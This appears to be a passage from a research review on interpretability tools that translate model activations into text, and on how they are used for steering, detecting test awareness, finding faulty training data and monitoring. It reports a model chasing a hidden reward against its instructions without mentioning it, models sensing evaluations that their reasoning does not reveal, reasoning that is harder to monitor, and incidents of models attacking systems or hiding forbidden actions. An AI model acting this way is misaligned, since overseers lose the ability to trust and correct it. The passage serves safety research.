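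This objective doesn't require the text to be true. The first copy might also encode information in a way that only the second can decode, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning.

A bigger problem is that the descriptions often include false claims about the input, which readers can catch by checking the text. For example, when the input was a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference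 was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

The method also lets researchers change a model's behavior. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token's activations, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had less effect. Since the edit didn't ask for odd numbers, this is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used.

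Another experiment examined whether a model represents that it is being tested, a concept without agreed labels. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety evaluations than in real use, and less often after edits that made the evaluations more realistic. This was true even when the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned a test.

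A tester can use the same approach for "deception", but it doesn't fully rule out a stand-in for the concept. The descriptions suggested an awareness of testing in two of 50 real coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic of testing had triggered the measure even though the sessions weren't tests.

These descriptions can help researchers find and repair faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, often well before the text gave any plausible clue to it. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Correcting such examples removes the source of the fault, whereas deleting a "Russian" direction could also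 damage legitimate answers in Russian.

The Jacobian lens, a simpler tool, reads concepts from a middle layer with a single linear map. Researchers build the map by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes in that layer's activations affect later activations, but some positions contribute mostly noise. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version that groups similar activations, fits a map to each group and gives little weight to groups with poor readings. In preliminary tests, this version was better at recovering the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

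### Current practice

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain everything in a network. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift by Anthropic's team towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

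One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches an answer. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also need to explain incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

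In an essay, Cammarata argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons instead of first training an SAE. He reports that almost none of the last-layer neurons in the 2014 classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that ordinary improvements in network design raised the share to 99–100% without changing the network's size or training data. If large language models are similar, testers could avoid feature splitting and absorption. They would still have to show that a neuron's apparent meaning predicts what the model does.

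Anthropic already builds monitors for models in public use from tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the evidence that the tools' descriptions can contain false details. Investigators can use a description to decide where to look, but they still have to confirm it by changing the input, intervening on the activations or finding the cause in the training data.
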